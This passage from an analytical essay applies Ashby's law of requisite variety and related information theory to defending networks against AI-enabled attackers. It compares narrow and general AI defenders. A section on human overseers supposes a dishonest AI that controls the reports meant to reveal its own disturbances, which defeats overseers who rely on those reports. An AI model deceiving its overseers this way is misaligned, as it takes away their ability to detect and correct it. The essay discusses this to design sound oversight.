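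The usual reference for counting by route is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods kept by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. It groups methods by the attacker's immediate goal (a "tactic") and divides them into techniques and narrower sub-techniques. For attacks on company networks, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) for the previous October make it possible to follow the catalogue over a year:

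| ATT&CK, company networks | October 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' software | 784 | 821 | 842 |
| Techniques | 216 | 222 | 227 |
| Sub-techniques | 475 | 475 | 479 |
| Detection strategies | 691 | 697 | 703 |
| Mitigations | 44 | 44 | 44 |

In a year MITRE added 58 pieces of software and 15 techniques and sub-techniques but no mitigations, though its separate list for industrial control systems grew from 52 mitigations in April to 53 in October. The mitigations are the closest thing in the catalogue to a count of attacks by the response they need. But they are broad headings, and MITRE can file a new countermeasure under an old one, so the total of 44 mitigations understates how many different things defenders have to do. The number of detection strategies keeps pace with the number of techniques and sub-techniques. The two were equal in October 2025 and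 April 2026, and in October 2026 there were three fewer detection strategies. By MITRE's count, recognising attacks therefore takes many more separate preparations than preventing them.

A catalogue of 227 techniques can still produce an enormous number of routes, because intruders combine them. Security Boulevard's *80% of Att&Ck Mitre Techniques Now Dedicated to Evasion and Persistence* (2026) reports that in 2025 the security company Picus analysed more than 1.1 million malicious files and mapped them to 15.5 million actions, about fourteen per file. There are about 7 × 10²¹ ways to choose fourteen different techniques from 227, or 73 bits, far more than the number of malicious files in the world. But if all the intrusions in a large group need a stolen password at some point, making stolen passwords useless stops them all, whatever the other thirteen steps are.

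The October 2026 release of ATT&CK includes new techniques that involve AI and a campaign in which attackers used AI to breach Mexican government infrastructure. The security company SCYTHE highlighted "Generate Content" and "Query Public AI Services" among the April additions. Judging by their names, both describe how attackers prepare, and defenders may be able to use an existing response against the resulting attack. These entries are weak evidence about what stronger AI will make possible, because MITRE catalogues operations that somebody has noticed and documented.

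### The effect of a tolerant goal

The number of responses a defender needs also depends on how many outcomes it can accept. Turning Ashby's bound round gives the defender's minimum. If *m* outcomes are acceptable and no outcome repeats in a column, one response can bring at most *m* attacks to an acceptable end. For *r* attacks, the number of responses, *c*, must therefore satisfy

c ≥ r/m

With 1,024 attacks and one acceptable outcome, a defender needs at least 1,024 responses. A hospital is in this position if it insists that no attack may have any effect. If it can also accept an hour's outage, a day of working on paper and the loss of one backup copy, *m* is four and the minimum falls to 256 responses, as in the earlier example. Each doubling of *m* halves the minimum. Printed forms and staff who know how to use them can therefore let a hospital manage with far fewer responses, although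 they don't stop any attack.

Analysts can misapply the formula because the number of outcomes, like the number of attacks, depends on the observer. Suppose the hospital can bear any outage shorter than two hours, and that shutting down the network and restoring it from backup ends every one of the 1,024 attacks within that time. If someone times the outages to the second, all 1,024 may differ. No outcome then repeats in the column, as Ashby's condition requires, and with 1,024 acceptable outcomes the formula gives a minimum of one response. If the hospital records each of them as "short outage", there is one acceptable outcome, but it fills the whole column, so the condition fails and the formula doesn't apply. One response is enough either way. An analyst who counts finely to show that nothing repeats, and then coarsely to count acceptable outcomes, will wrongly conclude that the hospital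 needs 1,024 responses. The mistake is easy to make because anyone who looks closely enough can find some difference between the results of any two attacks.

### When a new attack splits a group

A defender who groups attacks by response predicts that the response will work against every attack in the group, including those nobody has seen yet. A new attack can prove that prediction wrong. For example, a hospital with good backups can treat all ransomware that encrypts files as one kind of attack, because restoring the files works against every version. But if intruders also copy patients' records and threaten to publish them, backups can't prevent publication, and the group needs a second response.

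There are signs that attackers are moving in this direction. Picus found that use of the ATT&CK technique "Data Encrypted for Impact" fell by 38%, while techniques for invisibility and espionage saw what it called a massive surge. Picus is a vendor, and its sample consists of malicious files, so it misses intruders who log in with a stolen password and use no malware. Still, a defender who had planned only for encryption would be poorly prepared for the attacks Picus describes.

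The number of attack types can change without attackers doing anything new, because analysts sometimes split groups they find too broad and merge others. Until April 2026, ATT&CK had a single tactic for avoiding defenses, "Defense Evasion". MITRE then split it into "Stealth", for attackers who hide within legitimate activity, and "Defense Impairment", for attackers who disable or damage security tools. A post on the customer forum of the security company Palo Alto Networks argued that the two call for different detection strategies and "different response playbooks". In the same release, MITRE replaced nine techniques for attacking industrial control systems with sub-techniques of broader ones, so default passwords and hard-coded passwords now both come under "Insecure Credentials".

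These splits show that the count by response can rise, but premise 1 requires a large rise. When a new attack splits one group in two, the defender needs one more response, so the number of responses doubles only if every group splits. Where a single successful attack would be a catastrophe, however, the number of groups that split matters less than whether defenders can adapt by finding a response to the first attack that falls outside the existing groups.

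The strongest reason to expect many splits is that AI may make attacks more original as well as more numerous. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that when worms or botnets attack one target at large scale today, the attempts typically all fail or all succeed, so an attacker learns little more from a million copies of an attack than from one. AI could make large numbers of original attempts that are independent of one another, so some might succeed where others fail.

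Lohn nevertheless finds a mathematical advantage for the defender, in that small increases in the number or quality of defenses can make up for exponential increases in the number of independent attacks. To take invented figures, if each layer of defense independently stops nine attacks in ten, one more layer offsets a tenfold increase in attacks. This works only if every layer has some chance of stopping each attack. An attack outside all the groups the defender has prepared for may get through every layer every time, and then more layers of the same sort will not help.

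### Whether anyone has defined the states

Berrisford mainly objects to people applying the law to companies and nations without defining what they count. He calls such uses "more art than science". His example is a nation whose citizens are each rich or poor and communist or capitalist, which gives each citizen four possible states. He asks what the variety of such a nation would be with a million citizens, and he says that the variety of a large business is incalculable. The calculation is easier than he suggests, since a million citizens with four states each have a variety of two million bits if we count each citizen separately. But no government needs that number. If its only aim is to have no rich communists, as in Berrisford's example, it has to distinguish only two states per citizen.

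He concludes that, contrary to Heylighen and Joslyn, the law doesn't imply that a controller should maximise its own variety. His ideal is a "lean controller" that knows as little as it can about what it controls. A defender who took this literally would be poorly prepared for an attack that splits a group, because noticing the split may require information that had seemed irrelevant.

Writers who apply the law to AI often define variety more carefully, but the definition doesn't settle which differences matter. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which proposes a cybernetics of AI agents, adopts Ashby's definition but adds that a regulator with fewer states than its environment cannot neutralise all disturbances. That is the stronger version of the law, which Heylighen and Joslyn reject. *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* (2025), which proposes testing AI agents in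 a video game about building factories, explains variety as "complexity", but it recognises that variety in responses takes a lot of resources to maintain and that a system should reduce it when it isn't needed. By that reasoning, a defender who prepares for differences of form spends resources on responses it will never use.

Replacing variety with complexity can change the law's meaning. Gershenson (2014), in *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, first counts situations by the response they need. An industrial robot that installs four types of screw has to tell four situations apart, and adding two types raises the number to six. He then treats variety as a synonym for complexity and derives a "law of requisite complexity". But his own measure of complexity is highest when order and disorder are balanced and lowest in complete disorder. A completely random environment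 would therefore have the most variety and the least complexity, so the two laws would place opposite requirements on a controller.

Chin and colleagues come closer to what Berrisford asks for. In their example of a heating system in a blizzard, they name the relevant dimension, the temperature the system must handle, and treat time as another. Naming the dimensions would be harder for their example of courts that receive fake evidence, because someone would have to decide whether a forged photograph and a forged voice recording are one threat or two. The answer would depend on whether the same check exposes both.

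Researchers could test premise 1 directly by fixing a list of a defender's responses, letting AI systems of increasing ability attack a copy of the defended network, and counting the successful attacks that required a response not on the list. Even a thousandfold rise in attempts or malicious files would not by itself show whether the premise is true.

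## What the defender can see, and how fast

The second premise is that defenders can tell attacks apart in time to respond to each one. The rules of Ashby's game guarantee this, because R sees D's move before replying. But a hospital has to work out which attack is under way from log files, alarms and perhaps a nurse who notices that a screen looks odd, and sometimes the harm has already begun.

### The information in a response

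Ashby also stated the law in terms of entropy, and this version covers defenders who have to guess. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. H(D|R), read "H of D given R", is the uncertainty about the attack that remains for someone who knows only the defender's response. A pharmacist who sees only a doctor's prescriptions can work out a good deal about the patients' illnesses if the doctor prescribes different drugs for different illnesses, but nothing if the doctor picks drugs at random. The mutual information, I(D;R), measures how much the response reveals about the attack.

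The derivation takes three steps:

1. H(E) ≥ H(E|R). Knowing the response cannot, on average, make the outcome more uncertain.
2. H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R). No outcome occurs twice in a column, so under any one response different attacks lead to different outcomes, and the outcome is at least as uncertain as the attack.
3. H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R). This is the definition of mutual information.

Together they give

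H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R)

Ashby wrote the right-hand side as H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R), which is the same quantity. I(D;R) cannot exceed H(R), so having few responses still limits the defender. But I(D;R) can be much smaller than H(R), and then most of the defender's response variety is wasted. The often unsure defender in the earlier table had 8 bits of response variety but used only 5.

A smaller case shows what a weak detector does. Suppose there are sixteen equally likely attacks and sixteen responses, numbered so that response 7 cancels attack 7, and so on. With a perfect detector, the defender can hold the outcome constant. Now suppose the detector can report only whether the attack is one of 1–4, 5–8, 9–12 or 13–16. When it reports the first group, the defender has to pick a response, say number 1, without knowing which of the four attacks has arrived. No outcome repeats in that column, so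 the four attacks lead to four different outcomes. The same arithmetic applies to better and worse detectors:

| Groups the detector can separate | Information about the attack | Responses the defender can put to use | Fewest possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 8 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 bits | 16 | 1 |

If its detector separates four groups, the defender uses only four of its sixteen responses. Adding a hundred responses would not lower the minimum number of distinct outcomes, but a detector that separated eight groups would halve it.

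A detector can group attacks together without harm if they need the same response. In Aulin's formula, K bits of buffering lower the minimum variety of outcomes by K bits. If all four attacks in each group lead to the same outcome under the same response, K is 2 bits and the minimum falls to a single outcome.

The inequality also limits what intelligence can do for a defender. The response depends on what the sensors recorded, so it cannot carry more information about the attack than they did. If a network keeps no record of which files an intruder opened, a general AI can't reconstruct one, although it may make a good guess from other evidence. But many organisations record far more than anyone reads. Their logs contain distinctions that better analysis could use, whether by general AI or by a program written for that kind of log.

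### Correction channels

Ashby connected his law with a result from communication theory. Shannon (1948) imagined an observer who sees a message both as sent and as received, notes the errors caused by noise, and sends corrections to the receiver over a second line, the correction channel (shown in his *Schematic Diagram of a Correction System*). Under Shannon's tenth theorem, quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Shannon's Tenth Theorem*, this channel needs a capacity equal to the uncertainty about the original message that remains once the receiver has the damaged one. A suitable code can then correct all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors, which is impossible with less capacity.

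For example, suppose a line carries 1,000 binary digits a second and flips one in a hundred at random. It makes about ten errors a second, but the correction channel needs about 81 bits a second because it has to report where the errors are as well as how many there are. Similarly, knowing that ten computers out of a thousand are infected is much less useful to a defender than knowing which ten.

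Ashby matched his law term by term with Shannon's tenth theorem. Shannon's noise is the disturbance, the correction channel is the regulator, and the message is "no change". He concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. Krippendorff's *Tenth Theorem of Information Theory* calls the theorem an isomorph of the law of requisite variety, meaning the two have the same structure.

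Shannon's observer has a perfect copy of the original message, which a defender usually lacks. A defender has something like this when it can compare a program on disk with a fingerprint of the genuine version, but there is no genuine version of an employee's behaviour to compare against. Shannon's codes also spread corrections over long stretches of message, and a defender may not have time to wait that long.

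In one of Ashby's exercises, an insect's optic nerve has a hundred fibres that each carry twenty bits a second, or 2,000 in all, while the ten independent dangers it faces, each either present or absent in any second, require only 10. In another, a ship's bridge can signal one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second. This comes to about 6.3 bits a second, which experience shows is normally enough to cope with gusts, shoals and traffic. The general in Ashby's exercise who could not learn enough about the enemy would fail even with perfect intelligence, because he can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day (500 bits a minute for twelve hours) against enemy manoeuvres that amount to ten million. Information has to pass through the sensors, the decision and the action in turn, so the stage with the lowest capacity sets the limit.

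Touchette and Lloyd worked out how much a controller can achieve without any information. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare closed-loop control, which observes the system before acting, with open-loop control, which does not. They prove that

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

The left-hand side is the entropy that a closed-loop controller removes from the system. ΔH_open is the most that any open-loop controller could remove, and I(X;C) is the information the controller gathers about the system's state. Each bit of that information therefore lets the controller remove at most one bit of entropy beyond ΔH_open.

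Touchette and Lloyd give the example of a binary digit that may be 0 or 1, and a controller that can either leave it alone or flip it. If the controller doesn't read the digit first, it achieves nothing, because flipping an unknown digit gives another unknown digit. If it does, it can make the digit 0 every time. A controller that could set the digit to 0 directly would not need to read it. Touchette and Lloyd call such actions dissipative, because they bring many initial states to the same final state. In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, they compare open-loop control to a throttle or a hand brake, which works the same way whatever the state of the system.

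A library that restores its public computers from a clean copy every night is using a "set to 0" action. It does not have to find out which machines picked up malware that day. Restoring the computers does not recover a password that an intruder stole at noon, so it helps only against harm that lasts until the evening and that a clean copy can undo. Within those limits, a defender does not need premise 2.

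### Responses that arrive too late

Ashby's basic scheme also assumes that the regulator is fast. When a disturbance threatens, the regulator prepares its response before the two meet and produce an outcome. Ashby noted that the regulator must therefore work at a higher order of speed than the system it regulates. His example is a mouse that reaches its hole before the cat's claws strike.

When the regulator is too slow for this, it can still react to the error itself. A thermostat cannot detect somebody approaching with a cold flask, so it reacts only once the water has begun to cool. Ashby proved that such a regulator can never be perfect, because it gets information about disturbances only through their effects on the essential variables. The more steadily it holds those variables, the less information it gets. It can still be very useful where harm comes in degrees, because small errors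 then supply the information that prevents large ones. For example, an animal that has lost some water feels thirsty and drinks before the loss kills it.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, call regulation by error, which responds only after the error has occurred, primitive and inferior. A cow uses it only as a reserve for controlling its temperature. If its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, its temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already sensed the cold.

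Much computer security works by error, meaning that it responds only after some harm has occurred. In the ransomware example, the program that stops bulk encryption acts only after the first documents have been encrypted. That is tolerable if the hospital has backups of those documents. It doesn't help against an attack that does all its harm the first time it succeeds, such as the theft of a secret or the release of a contagious pathogen. For such attacks, the defender needs an earlier sign or a defense that works without one.

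In the entropy formula, a late response counts as no response. If the defender acts after the outcome has settled, the response that met the attack was whatever the defender was already doing. That would have been the same for any other attack, so it carried no information about this one. A defender this slow therefore does no better with perfect sensors than with none.

How much faster or smarter detection helps depends on where the delay is. Suppose an intruder needs thirty minutes from the first suspicious login to reach the patients' records. A monitoring program raises an alarm within a minute, the analyst on duty takes forty-five minutes to get to it and decide what to do, and disconnecting the machine takes five. The defense takes fifty-one minutes, which is too slow. A program that raised the alarm in one second would still be too slow, and so would one that analyzed the intrusion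 far better but waited for the same analyst. If the program may disconnect the machine by itself, the defense takes six minutes and stops the intruder in time, with no improvement in intelligence. Permission to act raises effective variety here, but it also leads to some mistaken disconnections.

These figures are invented, but the problem seems real. The Apple breach was detected slowly, and the AI in the espionage operation that Chin and colleagues describe made requests rapidly. A defense that puts a person between each alarm and each response will have trouble with an attacker that fast, however capable the person is.

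Two intervals would measure the problem across many organisations: the time from the disclosure of a software flaw to its first use in an attack, and the time from an intrusion to its detection. Average detection time leaves out intrusions that nobody has found, which may well be the ones that lasted longest. A shrinking interval between disclosure and attack leaves less time to install the patch, but that alone is not a reason for more general AI, since a company that installs patches automatically may beat attackers who are much more inventive than its staff. If attackers use a flaw before anyone discloses it, the interval is negative and faster patching does not help, so the defender must recognise the attack by what it does.

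### Whether a good defender must model the attacker

Conant and Ashby's theorem seems to prove that a defender must understand what it faces well to choose the right response every time. The theorem concerns a regulator whose actions, R, combine with events in the rest of the system, S, to produce outcomes, Z. At an airport, R is what happens in the control tower, and S includes the aircraft's positions and remaining fuel. An optimal regulator minimizes the entropy of Z. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping from S to R that assigns one action to each state of the system.

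The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, and the two lead to different outcomes. It could then lower the entropy of outcomes by shifting some probability from the less frequent outcome to the more frequent one, so it was not optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. It can drop all but one of them without changing the result.

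This rule is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model. R's winning strategy in Ashby's first game is a model in this sense. If one response works in every state, a rule that always gives that response is also a model, although nobody could learn anything about the system by studying it. According to the paper's summary, the best simple regulator must be isomorphic with the system, which suggests a match in every detail. The proof establishes only a mapping, which may send a thousand states to one action.

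Conant and Ashby noted that some optimal regulators are not models, but these are more complicated than they need to be. Their result also requires the frequencies of the system's states to stay constant, or to change slowly enough for the regulator's rule to change with them. An attacker who deliberately switches methods may change those frequencies too quickly.

Later readers have been harsher. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth writes that the paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has ever seen on a mathematical work. The theorem does not show that a regulator reconstructs the values of a system's variables, as people who build models usually do. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the main theorem correct but trivial. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the result simple but worth knowing, and notes that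 people still debate whether the paper shows what its title claims. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform their tasks with apparently no model. They keep a weaker form of the idea, in which an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as if it held beliefs about its surroundings, so the model depends partly on the observer.

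In *Requisite Complexity*, Crutchfield is more sympathetic and sees today's research on complex systems as a revival of cybernetics. He also stresses that prediction is difficult even for systems that scientists understand well. A defender with an accurate model of an attacker's methods may likewise be unable to predict the next attack.

Two revisions of the theorem bring it closer to a defender's position. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* covers a regulator that sees only evidence about the system, as a defender sees logs. Such a regulator can base its action on the probabilities it assigns to the system's possible states, so if two sets of logs lead to the same probabilities, the same response suits both. Wentworth's revision shows that a regulator must build an internal model when an information bottleneck limits what it can pass on for later decisions. For example, a guard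 who can leave only a short note for the night shift, and doesn't know what will happen that night, does best to describe the state of the building instead of giving instructions for one emergency.

Wentworth's version partly supports the argument for general AI, because a regulator that prepares for many different tasks with limited memory needs a model that serves all of them. But neither version determines how broad the tasks are. For a smoke alarm, the system is the air in one room, and the model can be a single threshold. If the system is everything an attacker with general AI might do, the model has to be very broad, but that breadth comes from the first premise, not the theorem.

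### Human overseers and their throughput

*Requisite Variety*, an online post, makes a related argument about people who oversee AI. It concludes that people who want to control an increasingly complex system of AIs must dramatically improve their cognitive throughput or eventually surrender control. It gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner in a four-room flat. If the remote control has three buttons and each sends the robot to one room, the owner cannot have every room cleaned. The post defines requisite variety as the smallest number of responses that deals with every disturbance in a set, which is the same as grouping disturbances by the response they need and counting the groups.

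The post then generously assumes that a general AI reports truthfully, recognises every potential problem, and asks a team of people whenever it is unsure. The team can think only so fast, so as the system grows, questions may arrive faster than people can answer them. The author lists four possible outcomes. People might fall behind and lose control even though the AI wants them to keep it. They might enhance their own minds and keep up. The number of important decisions per hour might stay constant, which the author thinks would be extremely lucky. Or people might need to convey only a finite amount of information about what they want, after which the AI could manage without further questions.

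The last two possibilities involve neither enhancement nor surrender, so the post's headline conclusion is stronger than its argument supports. The post also labels its part about AI as speculative, and acknowledges in a footnote that the vacuum cleaner's owner could signal more rooms with sequences of presses. With two buttons, two presses are enough for four rooms. The problem is therefore better described as a shortage of time than a shortage of buttons, because people can express almost anything if they have long enough.

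One objection is that people partly choose how many decisions they have to make. The board of a company that grows tenfold does not take ten times as many votes, because it sets policies and delegates the rest, as Ashby's general could do with his divisions. The board then no longer sees most of what happens in its name, and with AI the consequences could be severe. But because people can delegate, a growing system does not automatically exceed human capacity.

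The post assumes that the AI is honest, but a dishonest AI poses a greater difficulty. Shannon's observer sees the original message directly, while an overseer who relies on an AI's own reports sees only what the AI sends. If the AI is the source of the disturbance, it also controls the channel that is supposed to reveal the disturbance, so reading the reports faster would not help. Overseers then need sensors that the AI cannot alter, such as a separate record of the commands it has executed.

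### What fast, narrow detectors can do

Speed and sensing do not clearly favor general AI. A program that looks for one sign can run on every machine, check every event and act within a fraction of a second. It works best when a few distinctions are enough to choose the response, as with the insect and its ten dangers. A large general model usually takes longer and costs more per event, so a defender would have little reason to use one to check a million logins when a simpler program would do.

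A fast detector can raise far more false alarms than real ones, and acting on them immediately makes the problem worse. Suppose that ten of a million daily logins are intruders, and that a detector catches all ten but wrongly flags one legitimate login in a thousand. It raises about 1,010 alarms a day, and only ten are real. At five minutes each, checking them takes about 84 hours of work every day. If the program automatically blocks every suspicious login, it locks out about a thousand legitimate users a day. A general AI might sort the alarms well by examining the context of each one, but a second narrow detector using different evidence could do much the same. If it also caught every intruder and wrongly flagged one legitimate login in a hundred, with errors independent of the first detector's, the two together would leave about ten false alarms a day.

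Defenders can also combine the two kinds of system by having the narrow one take a cautious first step. It might suspend a login or isolate a machine for ten minutes without identifying the attack, which gives a slower analyst, human or AI, time to choose among the other responses. This works when the first step causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, as with isolating a laptop. Cutting off a ventilator or a power station's control system for ten minutes may do more harm than the intruder would.

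The case for general AI is strongest for attacks that leave only faint signs in many places. An unusual order at a laboratory supplier, a strange login at a university and an odd question to a shipping company may mean nothing on their own. Each reaches a different detector, if any, so something has to compare them before the pattern shows.

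## Whether many narrow systems can supply the variety

According to Premise 3, only general AI has enough different responses. The obvious alternative is a collection of specialised programs that, for example, filter email, check orders for synthetic DNA and monitor the power grid. In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) wants the United States government to pay for defenses of this kind. Each model would learn what normal activity looks like in one field, such as the voltage readings at a substation, and respond to departures from it. Nouri doubts that general-purpose chatbots can protect the grid or screen DNA orders, but thinks specialised systems can.

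Whether a collection of narrow systems could have enough responses depends on its variety, not its generality. A chess program has variety without generality, because it can choose among many moves but only plays chess. A general AI can also have very little variety. If a water company uses one to guard its pumps but lets it do nothing except sound an alarm, it can only ring or stay silent, which gives it 1 bit of variety however much it knows about chemistry and software.

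### Ten specialists

Suppose a defender protects ten domains with a separate program for each. Each program has 100 responses and is useless outside its own domain. The programs have 1,000 responses between them, but they can all act at once, so the defender's full response is a combination of ten choices, one from each program. There are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, such combinations, which is 66.4 bits of variety.

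Now suppose that attackers have 100 kinds of attack in each domain and can strike in all ten at once. The number of combined attacks is also 100¹⁰, so the defender has exactly as many responses as Ashby's law requires for a constant outcome. If each program has the right response to each of its hundred attacks, the defense succeeds every time, even though none of the ten programs could do another's job.

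An argument for premise 3 can go wrong by multiplying the attacks across domains but only adding up the responses. This count sets 10²⁰ attacks against 1,000 responses, which makes the defense look hopeless. The responses multiply too. *Special Operations Forces* (Norman and Bar-Yam, 2016), a paper that extends Ashby's law to military organisation, gives the general rule that when the parts of a system act independently, the number of states of the whole is the product of the numbers of states of the parts.

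Dividing the work also makes the right responses easier to find. Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956) considers a problem whose answer has *n* components, each with *k* possible values. If only complete combinations can be tested, a search may take *k*ⁿ tests. If each component can be tested separately, *k* × *n* tests are enough. For ten specialists with 100 possible responses each, that is 10²⁰ tests if only combinations can be tested and 1,000 if each specialist can be tested separately. At a million tests a second, 10²⁰ tests would take about three million years, and 1,000 would take a thousandth of a second.

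### When one domain depends on another

The count fails only where the right response in one domain depends on what is happening in another. Imagine a hospital where one program controls the doors and another watches the computer network. When the fire alarm rings, the door program unlocks everything, including the drug store. A thief who has broken into the alarm system can therefore open the drug store by setting off the alarm. The right responses look like this:

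| | Alarm system working properly | Intruder in the alarm system |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm rings | Unlock every door | Unlock every door except the drug store, and send a guard to look for smoke |
| No alarm | Keep the normal locks | Keep the normal locks, and post a guard to watch for fire |

The door program may have all four responses and still choose badly, because it can't detect which column applies. It has enough variety but lacks information, which the entropy version of the law measures as I(D;R). The network program can supply that information with a single bit that means "intruder in the alarm system" or "no intruder". Neither program has to understand the other's work to send or receive that bit.

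The more the domains depend on one another, the larger the specialists' tables must be. If each of the ten specialists needs one yes-or-no fact from each of the other nine, its table grows from 100 rows to 100 × 2⁹, or 51,200, which a computer can easily handle. If each specialist needs to know exactly which attack is under way in every other domain, its table has 10²⁰ rows. Nobody can write that table, so the program would have to work out its answers from an understanding of how all the domains affect one another. A program that could do this would be close to what people mean by general AI. Premise 3 is therefore much stronger if the domains are tightly connected than if they are nearly independent.

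Ashby thought near-independence was normal in the physical world. If every variable affected every other, he wrote, turning the page of a book might make the lights change and the table start to move. He was more cautious about social and economic systems, but saw "reason to believe" that they also often break up into parts that can be handled separately. Neither observation offers much reassurance against an intelligent attacker, who can look for connections that designers overlooked, as a thief could exploit the link between the fire alarm and the drug store.

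Some connected problems need no central intelligence. Gershenson describes traffic lights that organise themselves, with each junction adjusting to the vehicles around it. He reports that this method performed close to the theoretical optimum at every traffic density in a comparison with a conventional method that does not adapt. The lights are narrow controllers, and their local adjustments produce a citywide pattern. But the drivers are not trying to jam the city, and the problem would be harder if they were.

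Stafford Beer, who applied Ashby's law to companies and other organisations, proposed another arrangement. *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* explains that his "viable system model" has five levels. Operating units at the bottom deal with the variety in their own field, and the levels above coordinate the units, improve present operations, plan for the future and set policy. Each level handles the variety it is responsible for and can pass the rest to another. The paper compares choosing between narrow and general tools to choosing between an assembly line, which makes one product quickly, and a human worker, who is slower but can make many things.

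In a defense built from many narrow systems, specialists would handle the common attacks and escalate anything strange. They might escalate to a team of people, a general AI or both, so the weak claim, that some defender somewhere needs general AI, may still be true. Escalation also depends on a specialist recognising when an attack is outside its competence, because a program that confidently classifies a new attack as a familiar one won't escalate it.

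### Threats of different sizes

Norman and Bar-Yam think that counting responses is not enough, because threats differ in scale. A person crossing a street has to avoid cars and fight off microbes, which call for entirely different kinds of action. Norman and Bar-Yam argue that no system can have the greatest possible variety at both scales. A limb moves only when many muscle fibres pull together, and while they do so they can't act separately.

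Acting independently, the ten specialists have 10²⁰ joint responses. If a threat is so large that all ten must do the same thing at once, they have only 100, and their variety falls from 66.4 bits to 6.6. If some worked in groups while others acted alone, their variety would be between these two figures. Norman and Bar-Yam plot a system's variety against scale and call the curve its complexity profile. Independent parts have a profile that starts high and drops quickly to zero. The atoms in a thrown baseball have a low, flat profile because they travel together, so someone who knows the path of one atom knows the path of them all.

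Norman and Bar-Yam mainly compare two systems in the body. The nerves and muscles produce large, coordinated movements, while the cells of the immune system sense and act locally with little central direction. The immune system cannot catch a baseball, and the muscles cannot remove a bacterium without destroying the tissue around it. They match conventional armies to the muscles and special forces to the immune system. They recommend a hierarchy for large operations because it filters out detail on the way up and sends one decision down to many people. That detail matters for small, varied threats, so they recommend letting the people on the spot decide how to respond.

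This is a theoretical argument with a biological analogy, and the paper doesn't test it against the results of military operations. But the arithmetic of independent parts is sound, and it applies to AI as much as to soldiers. A defender might face thousands of fraudulent messages, each needing a small separate judgement, and also an epidemic that requires hospitals, ports and vaccine factories to act on one plan. A general AI directing everything from the centre has the same trade-off between the two tasks as an army does. Running it as thousands of independent copies restores the fine-grained variety, but the copies must then be coordinated when a large threat arrives. Local freedom also has risks, which Norman and Bar-Yam compare to autoimmune disease, in which the body's defenses attack healthy tissue.

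### Attacks nobody listed

The best reason to want generality is that attackers may do something nobody has thought of. The ten specialists have 10²⁰ joint responses, but none of them helps in an eleventh domain. Suppose attackers find that a city's banks and telephone networks depend on time signals from satellites, and that no program watches those signals. The defender's variety in that domain is zero. A sufficiently general system could learn about satellite timing on the day of the attack, work out why the telephones are failing and suggest another source of time, which no collection of finished tables could do. At present, defenders mostly rely on people for this.

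Nouri's models deal with part of the problem because they learn what is normal and don't need a complete list of attacks. A substation monitor might detect odd voltages whatever caused them. But the defender must still work out how to respond, and the monitor covers only its own substation. Nouri's proposed check on DNA orders relies more on existing knowledge, since it compares each order with a database of fragments from known pathogens and looks for toxin genes and unusual combinations. A harmful sequence unlike anything in the database could pass.

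The adaptive immune system is evidence against the view that only general intelligence can deal with the unforeseen. It consists of B cells and T cells, white blood cells whose receptors bind to particular molecular shapes. B cells can also release their receptors into the blood as antibodies. Each developing cell assembles its own receptor gene by joining inherited segments, one from each of several sets, so people do not inherit a separate gene for each receptor. For the heavy chain of a human antibody, the sets have about 40, 23 and 6 segments, which gives some 5,500 combinations. The light chain has about 320. The two chains can pair fairly freely, so there are about 1.8 million combinations in all.

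Random changes where the segments join then multiply this number. Estimates of how many different antibodies human cells could make range from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁸, or 43 to 60 bits of variety. An adult has very roughly a trillion B and T cells, so the body contains only a sample of the possible receptors at any time.

The body selects which immune cells survive and multiply. It kills or silences most of the cells whose receptors bind strongly to its own tissues. When a microbe gets past the skin and other physical barriers, the few cells whose receptors happen to fit it multiply. B cells also mutate their antibody genes as they divide, and those that bind better multiply further. Some of the successful cells survive for years, so the response is much faster if the same microbe returns.

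This process needs no list of microbes. It can even produce antibodies against chemicals that did not exist until a chemist made them. Most of its variety is in recognition, because a handful of responses is enough for a huge number of attacks that differ in form. Antibodies block the microbe or mark it for destruction, and T cells kill infected cells or help other cells to act.

The immune system also does more than tell native from foreign. Norman and Bar-Yam point out that a cancer cell shares its owner's genome but is dangerous, while a bacterium that helps digestion is foreign but useful. Similarly, a company's detector that looked only for outsiders would miss a dishonest employee and flag a trusted contractor.

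The immune system's main weakness against new pathogens is delay. The right receptor may well exist, but the body has to find the few cells that carry it and multiply them, and a first response usually takes a week or more. A fast infection can kill the patient or spread to other people in that time. HIV also weakens the response by destroying T cells that help to organise it, and influenza keeps changing its surface, so old antibodies fit less well. Ashby's count of responses doesn't measure any of this, because it counts a response that exists somewhere in the body the same whether the body finds it in an hour or a month.

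Vaccines shorten the delay by exposing the immune system to a harmless sample before the real microbe arrives. Inventing them took general intelligence, but they work in people who don't understand them. The immune system is also a weaker counterexample than it seems, because its random search covers only molecular shapes and can't protect against a car crash or a forged prescription.

### Search without foresight

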